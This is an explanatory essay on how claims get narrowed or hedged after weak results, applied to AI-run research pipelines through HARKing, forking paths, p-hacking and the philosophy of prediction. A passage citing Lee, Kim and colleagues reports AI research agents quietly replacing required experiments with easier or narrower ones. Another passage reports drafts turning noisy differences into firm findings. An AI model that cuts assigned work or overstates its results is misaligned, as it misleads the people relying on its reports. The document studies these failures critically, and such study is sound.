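# Narrowing and hedging claims after weak results in AI-written research

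## What can happen to a claim when the results are weak

Narrowing a claim means replacing it with one that covers fewer cases, states a smaller effect or reaches a weaker conclusion. Hedging a claim means using words that lower the author's commitment to it, such as "may" or "in our setting". Empirical researchers do both when results are weak, and often they should, because a claim should go no further than its evidence. But an author can also choose a narrow claim because the favourable results happened to fall within it. AI systems now run experiments and write papers with little or no human help, and they face the same choice at several points in each run.

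### An invented example

Suppose a research pipeline (a system of AI agents that plans experiments, runs them and writes the paper) tests the claim that a new training method, M, beats a standard baseline on all 20 test datasets. Both methods are scored on their accuracy on examples that neither saw in training. M scores higher on 11 datasets and lower on 9. It wins on all five of the small datasets, but on only six of the 15 larger ones.

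Nine losses contradict a claim about all 20 datasets. The 11 wins do not point to a general advantage either, because if the two methods were equally good and each dataset were a coin toss, M would still win 11 or more about 41% of the time.

The claim has four parts that the author can now revise: the cases it covers (all 20 datasets), the outcome (accuracy), the size of the effect (any improvement at all) and the degree of certainty (stated without hedging).

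| Move | What the paper might then state | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Report the failure | "M did not beat the baseline across the 20 datasets" | The author gives up the claim |
| Run a stronger test | The original claim, after more training runs or on more datasets | The evidence; the claim stays as it was |
| Restrict the claim | "M beats the baseline on small datasets" | Cases covered |
| Switch to another measure | "M trains faster than the baseline" | Outcome |
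| Soften the wording | "M may offer modest gains" | Certainty ("may") and size ("modest") |
| Argue that no such method can work | "No method of this kind can beat the baseline" | Cases, which now include methods nobody tested; the conclusion also turns negative |

The last move needs far more evidence than one failed method can supply, although it looks modest because the author admits failure.

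To test a claim with software, a user has to specify the same parts. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) presents ARATest, a library that turns a written claim into an executable check. For each claim, the user specifies which cases count, which quantities to compare, and what relation must hold between them, including how many cases must satisfy it and how to treat small or uncertain differences. A universal claim fails if any case fails, while a count claim holds if at least a stated number of cases pass. So changing the claim about M from "on all 20 datasets" to "on at least 11 of 20" turns a failed check into a passed one on the same results, without a new experiment.

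ARATest includes a real example of a restricted claim. A published paper claims that, on four named datasets, LCA distance predicts accuracy on unfamiliar data better than ordinary accuracy does. LCA distance measures how far a model's mistakes are from the right answer in a hierarchy of classes. The reported correlations support the claim on all four datasets. On a fifth, ImageNet-v2, which the claim explicitly excludes, the order reverses, with a correlation of 0.582 for LCA distance and 0.980 for ordinary accuracy. ARATest labels such a reversal a documented boundary if the claim states the exclusion and an over-claim if it does not. This is a useful check on whether the claim's wording matches the results, but it does not take into account when or why the authors excluded the dataset.

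A researcher can limit a claim's scope before or after seeing the results. Scope set by design follows from what the researcher tested, whatever the results were. For example, a study of small datasets supports claims about small datasets. Scope set by result is chosen afterwards, because the favourable results fell inside it.

### Choosing after the results

Norbert Kerr, a social psychologist, coined the term "HARKing" (hypothesizing after the results are known) in *HARKing* (1998). It means presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if the author had held it before. FORRT's *HARKing*, a glossary entry from an open-science training project, gives an example of a narrowed claim, in which a researcher analyses subgroups, finds an effect in one, and writes an introduction with a hypothesis to match. Narrowing becomes HARKing when the author presents the narrow version as the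 original plan, though Rubin and others hold that some forms of HARKing are acceptable.

Many fields judge a result by its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect, and call the result statistically significant when that probability is below 5%. *Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) defines p-hacking as anything a researcher does to turn a non-significant p-value into a significant one. HARKing differs in that the researcher changes the hypothesis to fit the data, rather than changing the analysis. Restricting a claim to a subgroup can be either. Reporting the small datasets as support for M in general is closer to p-hacking, while presenting "M helps when data are scarce" as the original prediction would be HARKing.

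A researcher who runs a single analysis in good faith can run into the same statistical trouble as one who goes fishing, running many tests and reporting the best. Gelman and Loken (2013) explain how in *The garden of forking paths*. Let *y* be the data, φ the analysis choices (which cases to keep, which comparison to make) and *T* the resulting test. A researcher who fixes φ in advance computes *T*(*y*; φ). A researcher who runs one test, but would have made different choices had the data been different, computes *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)). Gelman and Loken call this problem forking paths, and they think it is far more common than fishing.

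In their invented example, Democrats and Republicans solve a math problem set in either health care or the military, to test the theory that context matters to partisans. If the pattern appears among men but not women, the researcher can reason that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. Either narrowed claim fits the theory and would seem like the obvious reading. Similarly, the pipeline's author can take wins on small datasets as a sign that M makes good use of scarce data, but could have taken wins on large ones as a sign that M scales well.

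Gelman and Loken also consider a researcher who admits all this and replies, "we found what we found". They partly sympathize, since a paper should report what turned up, not only what the author expected. But they argue that the p-value then loses its meaning, because it describes how often one fixed procedure would mislead, and the researcher did not follow a fixed procedure.

Preregistration, a dated public record of hypotheses and analyses made before anyone sees the results, is the usual remedy. Researchers can still narrow a claim, but readers can compare it with the wider one on record. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) preregistered five runs of an AI research system and excluded a pilot run from the count. After getting three results, Fujimura amended the plan to count the pilot, dropped the last planned run, and reported both changes as a deviation.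 Readers can discount the evidence accordingly only because they have the original plan.

When an author narrows a claim, the original result is often null, meaning that the test did not detect an effect. A null result doesn't necessarily mean that there is no effect. If M had a 65% chance of winning on any given dataset, it would still win on 11 or fewer of 20 about 24% of the time. It is therefore safer to write "We did not establish that M is better" than "M is no better". Both differ from the narrowed claim "M is better on small datasets".

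### Where a claim can change inside a pipeline

A claim starts as a proposal. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that generates machine-learning ideas, each with a hypothesis and an experimental plan, and discards those too close to published work. In Fujimura's system, the research agent wrote 15 to 17 candidate questions per run, and a second model criticised the top five. The critic changed the comparison or the measure in every run, but it never changed which question the agent picked.

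One of those runs began with the question of whether embeddings, which are numerical summaries of satellite images, help to match wetlands with similar water regimes. After the critique, the agent narrowed the question to whether embeddings add anything to public data on terrain, surface water and drainage. It would judge this against the labels in a national inventory, not against conditions in the field. The agent had run only short feasibility probes by then, so it was mostly setting the study's scope rather than responding to weak results.

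Experiments come next and produce the first results that can influence the claim. The AI Scientist's more open-ended version works through four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove components to see what each contributes. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the most promising experiment as the starting point for the next. Every pick is a fork in Gelman and Loken's sense, since other results would have led to other work. This kind of selection is widespread. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) audited 21 systems in *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* and found that 17 used a single score to decide what to keep or pursue.

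Some systems narrow their claims by design. Arbor, the agent in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), uses early experiments to test a broad mechanism and later ones to find its limits, as good scientists do. Until a further test confirms those limits, the claim's scope still rests only on the results that suggested it.

After a failed test, the system in *AutoResearch* (2026) can continue, revise, scale up or stop, and a hypothesis may end as supported, falsified or inconclusive. YouRA (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026) first tries to repair the code. If the test still fails, it redesigns the hypothesis, or returns to choosing a problem if the results directly contradict the hypothesis. After a redesign, the hypothesis in the paper can differ from the one that failed. YouRA keeps a registry of failed hypotheses, so its run log (the stored record of what a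 pipeline did, including discarded experiments) still contains the original.

Agents also cut their own scope without being offered the option. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave agents research directions from working scientists and inspected 64 of the runs by hand. In 21, the agent replaced required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower objective. In 34, it recognised that it had missed a requirement but documented the shortfall or continued with a weaker solution instead of fixing the problem. One agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, found that its method beat the baseline on one split of the data but did worse than the baseline when fitted to all of it. After many attempts to improve the method, it wrote the paper around those results and included the limitations. Lee and colleagues grant that such changes can be reasonable in research,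 but object that the agents were given a specific direction and did not carry it out.

A claim can also become stronger during drafting. The AI Scientist writes its paper from notes it took after each experiment, and a noisy difference in the notes can become a firm finding in the paper. *HydroMind* (2026) measured a similar problem in hydrology, where one language model studied four questions under three set-ups and submitted 84 claims. With general tools alone, 30% of the claims failed a recheck, all because they presented a difference as definite when random variation could explain it. Adding specialised modelling tools, which recorded the code and settings behind each claim, lowered the failure rate to 20%. When the agent also followed a research procedure that required it to write down acceptance criteria before seeing the final results, 5% failed. The procedure may have helped in other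 ways, and four questions is a small sample, but the pattern fits the view that deciding early what will count as a finding matters more than keeping good records.

The last stage is review. The AI Scientist has an automated reviewer that combines five separate reviews into one verdict. Fujimura's reviewer, a model from a different family, reran each study from its records. In the wetland run, it found that planned controls with shuffled embeddings changed the results as much as the real embeddings did. The draft's abstract had still reported the gain, which broke a rule the agent had written before seeing the results. The agent then restated its main finding as "an increment attributable to the embeddings was not established". This narrowing made the claim match the evidence. Two AI projects discussed later also ended in hedged negative papers.

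### One sentence, two histories

Suppose the paper on M includes the sentence "M beats the baseline on small datasets". The pipeline may have planned that test from the start, because M's design should need less data, and run the 15 larger datasets for contrast. Or it may have searched for a pattern after getting the 11 wins and 9 losses, and found the five small datasets. The sentence and the five results behind it would be the same in both cases.

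A win for M on all five datasets in a group is stronger evidence if the group was chosen in advance. If the two methods were equally good, M would win on all five in such a group about 3% of the time (1 in 32). If the author would have reported the same result for any of four separate groups of five, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 12%, and the author could have grouped the datasets in many other ways.

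A reader may not be able to tell honest scoping from selection by the sentence alone. The run log would often show which it was, but readers seldom get one. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 research systems and found that only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

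## Which narrowed claims the evidence still supports

The best defence of narrowing is that a narrow claim is at least as probable as any wider claim that implies it, whatever the evidence. For example, "M beats the baseline on all 20 datasets" implies "M beats the baseline on the five small datasets", so anyone who believes the first should be at least as confident in the second. An author who retreats to the narrow claim therefore seems to be taking less of a risk. This reasoning is correct, but it gives the narrow claim very little support once the results have contradicted the wider one.

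### What the wide claim guarantees

In symbols, P(B | E) ≥ P(A | E) for any evidence E. If A is about the scores in this one experiment, the nine losses reduce its probability to zero. If A is about M's average score over many training runs, its probability is still close to zero, because bad luck could explain some of the losses but hardly all nine. In both cases, the inequality guarantees only that B's probability is at least roughly zero, which is true of any claim.

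The failure of A also makes B less likely. Suppose that before the experiment the author gave A a probability of 30% and B 40%. All of the 30% lies within the 40%, because B is true whenever A is. Ruling out A removes that 30%, which leaves B with 10% out of the remaining 70%, or about 14%. In general, P(B | not A) = (P(B) − P(A)) / (1 − P(A)), which is never higher than P(B). This calculation leaves out M's wins on all five small datasets, which are the real support for B. How strongly they support it depends on how the author picked out those five.

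The failure of a broad claim does little to support a narrower one, as a problem in algebra shows. The Jacobian conjecture is the claim that every polynomial map of a certain kind, in any number of variables, has an inverse that is also a polynomial map. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with an AI model, posted a counterexample in three variables, as Smithsonian Magazine reported in *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. That refuted the general conjecture but left the two-variable case open, according to the blog post *the tool is not the author*. The counterexample doesn't apply to this narrower claim, but that is no reason to believe it.

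Results that support a wide claim may not support a narrower version of it. The encyclopedia entry *Confirmation Theory* explains that "the evidence confirms the hypothesis" can mean either that the hypothesis is probable given the evidence or that the evidence raises its probability. In the 1940s, the philosopher Carl Hempel proposed that evidence for a hypothesis is also evidence for everything the hypothesis implies, a principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) calls the special consequence condition. The principle holds if "confirms" means "makes probable" but fails if it means "raises the probability". If M had won on all 15 larger datasets before anyone ran it on the five small ones, those wins would make a clean sweep of all 20 more likely. But they need not make wins on the small datasets any more likely, because performance on large datasets may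 have nothing to do with performance on small ones, so a claim narrowed to the small datasets would need results from those datasets.

### Design, results and new claims

In the 20-dataset example, the study's design might limit its scope to one type of data. If all 20 datasets contain images, the paper should limit its conclusions to images, however many times M wins. Even with that limit, 11 wins and 9 losses are no sign that M has a general advantage on image datasets.

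The results determined the scope of "M beats the baseline on small datasets" if the author looked for a pattern after seeing the scores. The sentence is also ambiguous. The original claim, about 20 particular datasets, did imply that M beats the baseline on the five small ones among them. But most readers will take the sentence to be about small datasets in general, including untested ones, and the original claim never implied that. So the argument that the narrower claim follows from the original often doesn't cover the sentence that ends up in the abstract.

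Other revisions are new claims. The original claim was about accuracy, so "M trains faster than the baseline" doesn't follow from it. Neither does "M helps more on small datasets than on large ones", although it looks like a restricted version of the original. M could beat the baseline by the same margin on every dataset, or by a larger margin on the large ones. New claims can still be well supported. If M trained in half the baseline's time on all 20 datasets, the author would have a solid finding about speed, though not the one the experiment was designed to test.

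### How much can luck produce?

Chance alone produces favourable cases, and an author who sets a claim's scope after seeing the results can always include them. Statisticians call this the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, after a man who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a target around the tightest cluster of holes.

If M has no effect, a test on any one subgroup still has a 5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05. With *k* independent subgroups, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is 40% for 10 subgroups and 64% for 20. A pipeline could reach 20 just by testing each dataset separately over repeated training runs. Some of these chance findings will favour the baseline. If the tests are two-sided and the author reports only results in M's favour, the figures drop to 22% and 40%, which is still far above the 5% that a reader would assume.

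In practice, subgroups overlap, since the small datasets may also be the ones with noisy labels or few classes. The tests are therefore not independent, and the chance of a false finding grows more slowly than the formula implies. It still grows, but nobody can say exactly how fast without knowing which subgroups the author would have been willing to report. Medical researchers have the same problem when a drug seems to work in only one group of patients.

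Selecting individual datasets is worse. Suppose again that M has no effect, and that the measured difference on each dataset is normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. M will appear to win on about half the datasets, and its average gain on those will be about 0.8 points (√(2/π), the mean of the positive half of the distribution). An author could truthfully report that M improved accuracy by 0.8 points on the 11 datasets where it won, and add that the chance of winning on 11 out of 11 is only 1 in 2,048. But that probability applies only if the author picked the 11 datasets in advance. New runs on the same 11 would show an average gain of zero.

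The fresh runs have to resample whatever caused the error. If M's gain came from lucky random starting weights, retraining with new ones is enough. If the test set happened to contain examples that suit M, retraining and scoring on the same test set will reproduce the gain, so the author also needs new test examples.

Restricting the claim to a group that the author can describe, such as "small datasets", makes the overestimate smaller, because the group includes some losses along with the wins. But if the author splits the 20 datasets into four groups of five and reports the best one, that group will still show an average gain of about 0.46 points when M has no effect. The estimate is also too high when the effect is real. If M were 0.3 points better on every dataset, the datasets where it won would show an average gain of about 0.9 points, three times the true gain.

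### A few ordinary choices

These calculations cover one kind of choice at a time, but researchers usually have several. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated four choices that were common in experimental psychology in *False-Positive Psychology*. They drew random data with no real effect, starting from two groups of 20 observations each, and ran several reasonable analyses on every sample. They repeated this 15,000 times and counted how often at least one analysis gave a p-value below 0.05.

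| What the researcher is free to do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Use either of two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first test is not significant | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or report that the effect depends on gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| Choose the outcome measure and the sample size | 14.4% |
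| Choose the outcome measure, the sample size and the use of gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Two of the four choices narrow a claim. A researcher can drop one of three conditions, which reduces the cases the claim covers, or restrict the claim to men or to women after finding that an effect depends on gender. Each choice alone raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 12%, but combining all four raises it above 50%.

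Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to show what such a paper would look like. In the short report, 20 undergraduates listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track. After adjusting for fathers' ages, the researchers found that the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). A song cannot change anyone's age, yet every statement in the report was true. In a fuller report, printed in the same article, they explained how they got this result. They had tested 34 students but left out those who heard a third song. They had also asked a dozen questions, checked the results after every 10 or so participants, and had no rule for when to stop. Without the adjustment for father's age, the difference was not significant (p = 0.33).

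The 61% figure comes from simulations in which there is no effect and a researcher uses all four freedoms. The share of published findings that are false also depends on how often researchers test true hypotheses and how many of these freedoms they actually use. Yet many articles cited the simulations as a sign that psychology has a high rate of false findings, as Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) observes.

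Simmons and colleagues asked authors to disclose every condition and measure, the rule for ending data collection, and the results with any excluded observations put back. They considered requiring a smaller p-value from researchers who had made more choices, but rejected the idea because nobody can tell how many choices contributed to a given finding. They accepted exploration, but said a researcher who finds something that way should either report it as exploratory or repeat the study exactly, with the same design and analysis. *False-Positive Citations* (2018) still called for full disclosure but especially emphasized preregistration.

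To repeat the study, the author with the five wins would run M on five new small datasets. If M won on all five, that result would be as unlikely by chance as it looks.

### Would the boundary have moved?

The usual statistics apply to a narrowed claim only if the author would have drawn the same boundary had the results gone the other way. Suppose M had lost on the small datasets and won on the large ones. If the paper would still have been about small datasets, and would have reported that M does badly on them, the boundary did not depend on the results. If the paper would instead have claimed that M works on large datasets, the five wins are much weaker evidence than they look. Asking what the paper would have claimed is a way to check a single claim for Gelman and Loken's forking paths.

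The reasoning behind the test doesn't depend on p-values. If an observation raises the probability of a hypothesis, then failing to make that observation must lower it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a case from the psychologist Robyn Dawes, in which a father is suspected of abusing his child. A forensic psychiatrist takes a report of abuse from the child as a sign of guilt, but takes the lack of a report as a sign that violence has frightened the child into denial. The two answers cannot both raise the probability of guilt. Similarly, if M would have been called promising after wins on small datasets and also after wins on large ones, then neither pattern is evidence that M is promising.

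Authors can't reliably judge what they would have done if the data had been different. Gelman and Loken imagine a researcher who insists that the analysis would have been the same whatever the data, and they find this hard to believe from someone who could have preregistered the analysis and did not. They also compare two studies of the menstrual cycle, published in the same journal in the same year. One counted days 6 to 14 as fertile and compared them with all other days. The other compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. The researchers who used days 6 to 14 defended that choice as standard practice in their field. But if a field has several standard practices, the data can still influence which one a researcher follows. With an AI agent, someone can check for this by rerunning the agent and seeing what it does with different results.

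A specific reason can support a claim's boundary almost as well as a plan does, even if the author chose the boundary after seeing the results. Suppose M's design should let it learn from less data, but the author thinks of small datasets only after noticing the five wins. The claim seems to fail the test because the data suggested the boundary. But the same reason would not have supported a different boundary. If M had won only on large datasets, the author would have had to admit that the design did not work as intended.

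It also changes how probable the claim was to begin with. Suppose that M, if it helps on small datasets, wins on 90% of them. Five wins out of five are then about 19 times as likely as if M made no difference (0.9⁵ against 0.5⁵). Those wins would raise the probability of a claim that started at 50% because of the design to 95%, but would raise one that started at 2%, as one of many patterns the author might have noticed, to only 28%. Gelman and Loken make a similar point about an experiment on extrasensory perception, in which people guessed where a picture would appear and were right 53.1% of the time. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, the data imply a probability of over 99% that people can do better than chance. Gelman and Loken think that assumption is wrong for an idea with no record of success.

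So a prior reason helps only if it would have ruled something out.

Whether an exclusion for technical reasons is acceptable can depend on which methods failed. Suppose the author drops the four largest datasets because training ran out of memory. If both methods ran out of memory, the author would have dropped those datasets whatever the accuracy scores were, so the boundary passes. If only M did, the exclusion removes four cases where M failed, even though the author never looked at an accuracy score before making it.

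Sometimes a boundary fails the test but most of the claim survives. Suppose M had won on 19 of the 20 datasets, and the author wrote that M beats the baseline "except on dataset 7". If the two methods were equally good, M would win on 19 or more datasets only about once in 50,000 experiments, so the evidence for a broad advantage is excellent. But there is little reason to think that dataset 7 is special, because with different luck the exception would have been a different dataset.

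Large effects also support a narrowed claim. Gelman and Loken note that having many possible comparisons would not be a huge problem if real differences were large and measurement errors small. If M beat the baseline by 15 points on each of the five small datasets, with an error of 1 point on each, regrouping the datasets could not have produced that result from chance. M's advantage on those five datasets would be real, though the boundary between small and large might be slightly off, and something other than dataset size might explain the advantage.

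### Why proofs are different

Mathematicians often narrow a claim after failing to prove the general version. If they prove a special case, the proof fully supports it, no matter when they chose to narrow the claim.

A recent example is Hadwiger's covering conjecture, which holds that any convex body (a solid shape without dents or holes) in *d* dimensions can be covered by 2^*d* smaller copies of itself in the same orientation. A three-dimensional cube needs all eight copies, because no smaller copy can contain two of its corners. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in the 1950s but did not fully prove the conjecture in any higher dimension for nearly seventy years. Aiger, Har-Peled and Žužić published a proof for three dimensions in November 2026, in *Hadwiger's Covering Conjecture in Three Dimensions*. An AI system built on Google's Gemini 4 found the proof with little human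 steering, and another produced a version for Lean, software that checks proofs step by step.

The claim is limited to three dimensions because the method doesn't work in higher ones. Two of the eight smaller copies correspond to opposite viewing directions, and together they cover everything except the rim of the shape as seen from those directions. In three dimensions the rim is a closed loop, and the proof finds a direction from which the loop is short enough to cut into six arcs that each fit inside one smaller copy. In four dimensions the rim is a two-dimensional surface, which can't be cut up by length. Aiger and colleagues state this limit and leave higher dimensions to other methods. They would surely have claimed four dimensions if the argument had worked there, but that doesn't weaken the theorem.

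A valid proof cannot succeed by luck. Its steps are valid however many other statements the mathematician attempted, whereas the meaning of a p-value depends on everything else the researcher might have tried. Aarhus University reports that AlphaProof Nexus, an AI system for mathematics, resolved 9 of 353 open problems from the collection of Paul Erdős. The other 344 attempts don't make those nine solutions any less certain. But if a pipeline ran 353 experiments with no real effects, it could expect about 18 p-values below 0.05, so nine significant results from that many experiments would be weak evidence of any real effect.

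Selection matters again in mathematics when someone uses special cases as evidence for the general claim. The Cohen–Lenstra conjecture is a family of statistical predictions about class groups, which measure how far a number system departs from unique factorisation. In December 2026 Google DeepMind's AI agents proved the prediction for the prime 5. Radar Digital points out in *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) that this is a specific case and not the whole conjecture. The proof settles that case. It also gives some encouragement about larger primes, though this is limited because the case was one that mathematicians could reach with existing methods.

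## Whether it matters when a hypothesis was thought of

A proof is equally good whether the theorem was the mathematician's original goal or a fallback. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether data support a hypothesis less if someone thought of it after seeing the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) reports that William Whewell thought a theory could not predict a surprising result correctly by chance, while John Stuart Mill thought such successes impressed only the ignorant. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes argued that predictions seem special because people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some reason for it, and that the extra support comes from that reason rather than from when the hypothesis was proposed.

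If Keynes was right, the author with five wins on small datasets can claim that "M helps on small datasets" without saying when they thought of the hypothesis. Norbert Kerr's 1998 article on HARKing argues that omitting this does harm.

### Kerr's objections

Kerr listed twelve possible harms of HARKing, which *The Costs of HARKing* (Rubin, 2022) disputes one by one. The first is that a false positive can become a theory that is hard to get rid of. An author who presents a hypothesis as a prediction doesn't warn readers that it came from the data and may rest on luck. HARKing can also hide failed hypotheses, and it lets authors use tests meant for predictions, such as one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction and reach significance more easily. Kerr also considered HARKing a breach of the duty to report one's work honestly and completely.

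Two of Kerr's concerns are about a claim's scope. He worried that authors who build a hypothesis around one effect in one experiment would neglect earlier findings and produce narrow theories tied to particular settings. He also worried that vague, broad theories would survive because authors can adjust them to fit nearly any result. Rubin replies that readers can see when a theory is narrow or vague and lower their opinion of it. That works for vagueness, but readers can't tell from a clear, ordinary claim like "M helps on small datasets" how the author chose it.

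HARKing seems to be common. Rubin (2017), in *When Does HARKing Hurt?*, collected six surveys in which between 27% and 58% of researchers admitted to it, with an average of 43%. The surveys covered psychologists and management researchers, and one asked more broadly about any change of hypothesis after data collection.

### Arguments that the order matters

Karl Popper judged theories by what they rule out. He called a change to a theory ad hoc if it explained away a bad result and had no other testable consequences. He objected to such changes because he thought science should aim for theories that rule out more. Suppose a researcher first claimed that a method beats the baseline on any dataset, and then narrowed the claim to small datasets. The new claim is still testable, but any result that refuted it would also have refuted the old one.

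Imre Lakatos allowed researchers to keep a central idea and adjust the assumptions around it, as long as each new version predicted some new and unexpected fact. A researcher could meet this standard for M by explaining why dataset size matters. If M helps because data are scarce, it should start to beat the other method on the 15 larger datasets when both train on only a small random sample of each, a prediction that did not follow from the original claim.

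Both philosophers' standards are more useful for deciding which revisions are worth pursuing than for measuring how strongly the five wins support the narrowed claim. Neither philosopher provides a way to measure that support, and Popper even denied that evidence could make a theory probable.

In *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts* (2014), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues that data are good evidence for a hypothesis only if they fit it and such a good fit would be improbable if the hypothesis were false. If a researcher used the data to construct the hypothesis, the method of construction must meet the second condition. Searching many groups of datasets for one where M wins fails this condition, because the search will often find one even if M makes no difference.

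But Mayo accepts some hypotheses that come from the data. When someone dented her 1976 Camaro, she looked for a car near the scene whose tail fin matched the dent. The police then had its driver back into the Camaro. The fin fitted perfectly and had silver paint chips on it. Mayo had used the dent to find the car, but it was still good evidence against the driver because such a close match would have been very unlikely if another car had been responsible.

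She treats excuses for awkward results the same way. Immanuel Velikovsky claimed that cataclysms had struck the ancient world, and when a culture had left no record of them, he proposed that its people had collective amnesia. He could have said this about any such culture, whether or not its people had forgotten anything, so the excuse does not support even the modest claim that the culture in question is not a counterexample.

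In 1919, by contrast, astronomers discarded a set of eclipse photographs that seemed to contradict Einstein's prediction about starlight. They had evidence that the sun's heat had distorted a mirror. Mayo considers the exclusion sound, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the philosopher Robert Hudson has questioned it on historical grounds. M's author could similarly drop a dataset after measuring how many of its labels are wrong, but M's loss alone would not justify assuming that the labels are bad.

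Mayo's condition concerns how often a method produces a false hypothesis, not how often it produces some hypothesis. Mayo uses this distinction to answer the objection that a bathroom scale fails the condition because it always produces a weight that fits its own reading. A good scale always gives an answer, but the answer is rarely wrong. A researcher who keeps collecting data until a confidence interval excludes zero will also always get an answer, even when the true value is zero. So a pipeline is at fault if its findings are often false, not merely because it always finds something to report.

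Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober explain the value of prediction through overfitting, which means fitting a theory so closely to the data that it also captures the noise. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that building a theory around known data is a bad method only if it doesn't guard against this. One safeguard is the Akaike score, which estimates how well a model will predict new data. It is the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data, minus the number of adjustable parameters, *k*. Higher scores are better. For M's 11 wins and 9 losses, the scores are:

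| Model of M's results | *k* | Log-probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| M has a 50% chance on every dataset | 0 | −13.9 | −13.9 |
| M has the same unknown chance on every dataset | 1 | −13.8 | −14.8 |
| M has one chance on small datasets and another on large ones | 2 | −10.1 | −12.1 |
| The same, also counting the choice of size as the dividing factor and the choice of cut-off | 4 | −10.1 | −14.1 |

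Splitting the datasets by size gives the best score if the author planned the split. If the author searched for it, two further choices are enough to make it score worse than the coin toss. This calculation is rough, because the Akaike score is meant for larger samples and a choice made during a search isn't exactly a parameter. But it shows why timing can matter to some readers and not others. A reader who knows every choice the author made can work out the penalty without knowing any dates. A reader who doesn't can still learn something from the fact that the author predicted the split, because the author then cannot have fitted it to the results.

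Prediction can also be evidence about the person who makes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher in which one person correctly predicts 99 coin tosses, and another watches the same tosses and recites the results afterwards. Both then predict heads on the next toss. Most people would trust the first person, who must have some reliable method. Marc Lange points out that this difference in trust nearly disappears if the tosses alternate between heads and tails, because then anyone can see the pattern.

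### Arguments that it does not

The date when evidence was discovered is, on its own, a poor guide to whether it supports a theory. Astronomers already knew how Mercury's orbit behaved when Einstein developed general relativity. The philosopher Elie Zahar argued that the orbit still counted as novel evidence because Einstein had not used it to build the theory. John Worrall developed this idea and came to hold that what matters is whether the theorist needed the data to build the theory.

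His main example is the wave theory of light. The theory does not specify the wavelength of sodium light, so physicists can work it out from the pattern of light and dark bands that the light produces. The bands support that value only if there is independent evidence that light is a wave, which the bands themselves do not provide. Similarly, if the author uses M's scores to set a cut-off at 5,000 training examples, the scores support that cut-off only if something else shows that M's advantage depends on training set size. If M's design already implies the cut-off, the author doesn't need the scores to find it, and they count as evidence even if the author saw them first.

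Mark Rubin applied this distinction to HARKing in a 2017 paper, where he distinguishes between hypotheses that researchers construct from their results and hypotheses that they find in the literature afterwards. Suppose a researcher expects expressions of prejudice to raise self-esteem, finds the opposite, and then finds an older paper that predicted this result. Rubin compares this to a sharpshooter who misses the target, brushes dust off the barn wall, and finds that the bullet hit another target that someone painted years ago. He argues that the result is a fair test of the older hypothesis because the old target did not depend on the shot.

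An author can still choose an older hypothesis because it fits the results. If some earlier papers had predicted that methods like M would do best on small datasets, and others that they would do best on large ones, the author could find support for either result. The author's choice of hypothesis would then depend on M's results, even though the hypotheses themselves were formed independently of them.

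Rubin's 2017 advice was stricter for constructed hypotheses. He said authors should always disclose them, keep them simple, and check that they agree with earlier theory and evidence. He warned that hypotheses with many qualifications, such as the claim that prejudice raises self-esteem only among black women aged 50 or more, probably describe quirks of the sample.

By 2022 Rubin had concluded that his earlier position was inconsistent. In his new example, a researcher finds that eating apples improves students' mood, and only then learns of a theory that vitamin C improves mood and of evidence that apples contain a lot of it. Readers can use that theory and evidence to judge how plausible the hypothesis was without the new result, then take the result into account. They can do this even if they wrongly believe that the researcher predicted the result, so Rubin considers the timing itself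 uninformative.

Kerr had considered this approach and doubted that people who know a result can judge fairly how likely it seemed beforehand. Rubin answers that readers can inspect the published reasoning, whatever the researcher privately feels. This is a good answer to the worry about biased memory, but it does not address Gelman and Loken's worry that the author could have argued just as tidily from the opposite result.

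In his paper *HARKing*, the philosopher Aydin Mohseni rejects the usual accounts of why HARKing is harmful. He measures reliability by the share of significant findings that are false, and argues that HARKing can raise or lower reliability. The effect depends on whether the hypotheses researchers choose after seeing the data are more or less likely to be true than those they choose beforehand. Suppose that tests detect 80% of real effects and have a 5% false-positive rate. About 6% of the significant findings will be false if half of the hypotheses are true, compared with 54% if one in 20 is true.

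These percentages stay the same however many independent hypotheses a researcher tests, as long as the researcher doesn't favour some significant findings over others. Testing more hypotheses makes at least one false finding more likely, but it also turns up more true ones. On this view, searching is harmful mainly because it tends to lead researchers to test implausible hypotheses, so a search does not by itself ruin the evidence. Trying several analyses of the same hypothesis and reporting the best is still a problem, because it raises the false-positive rate above 5%.

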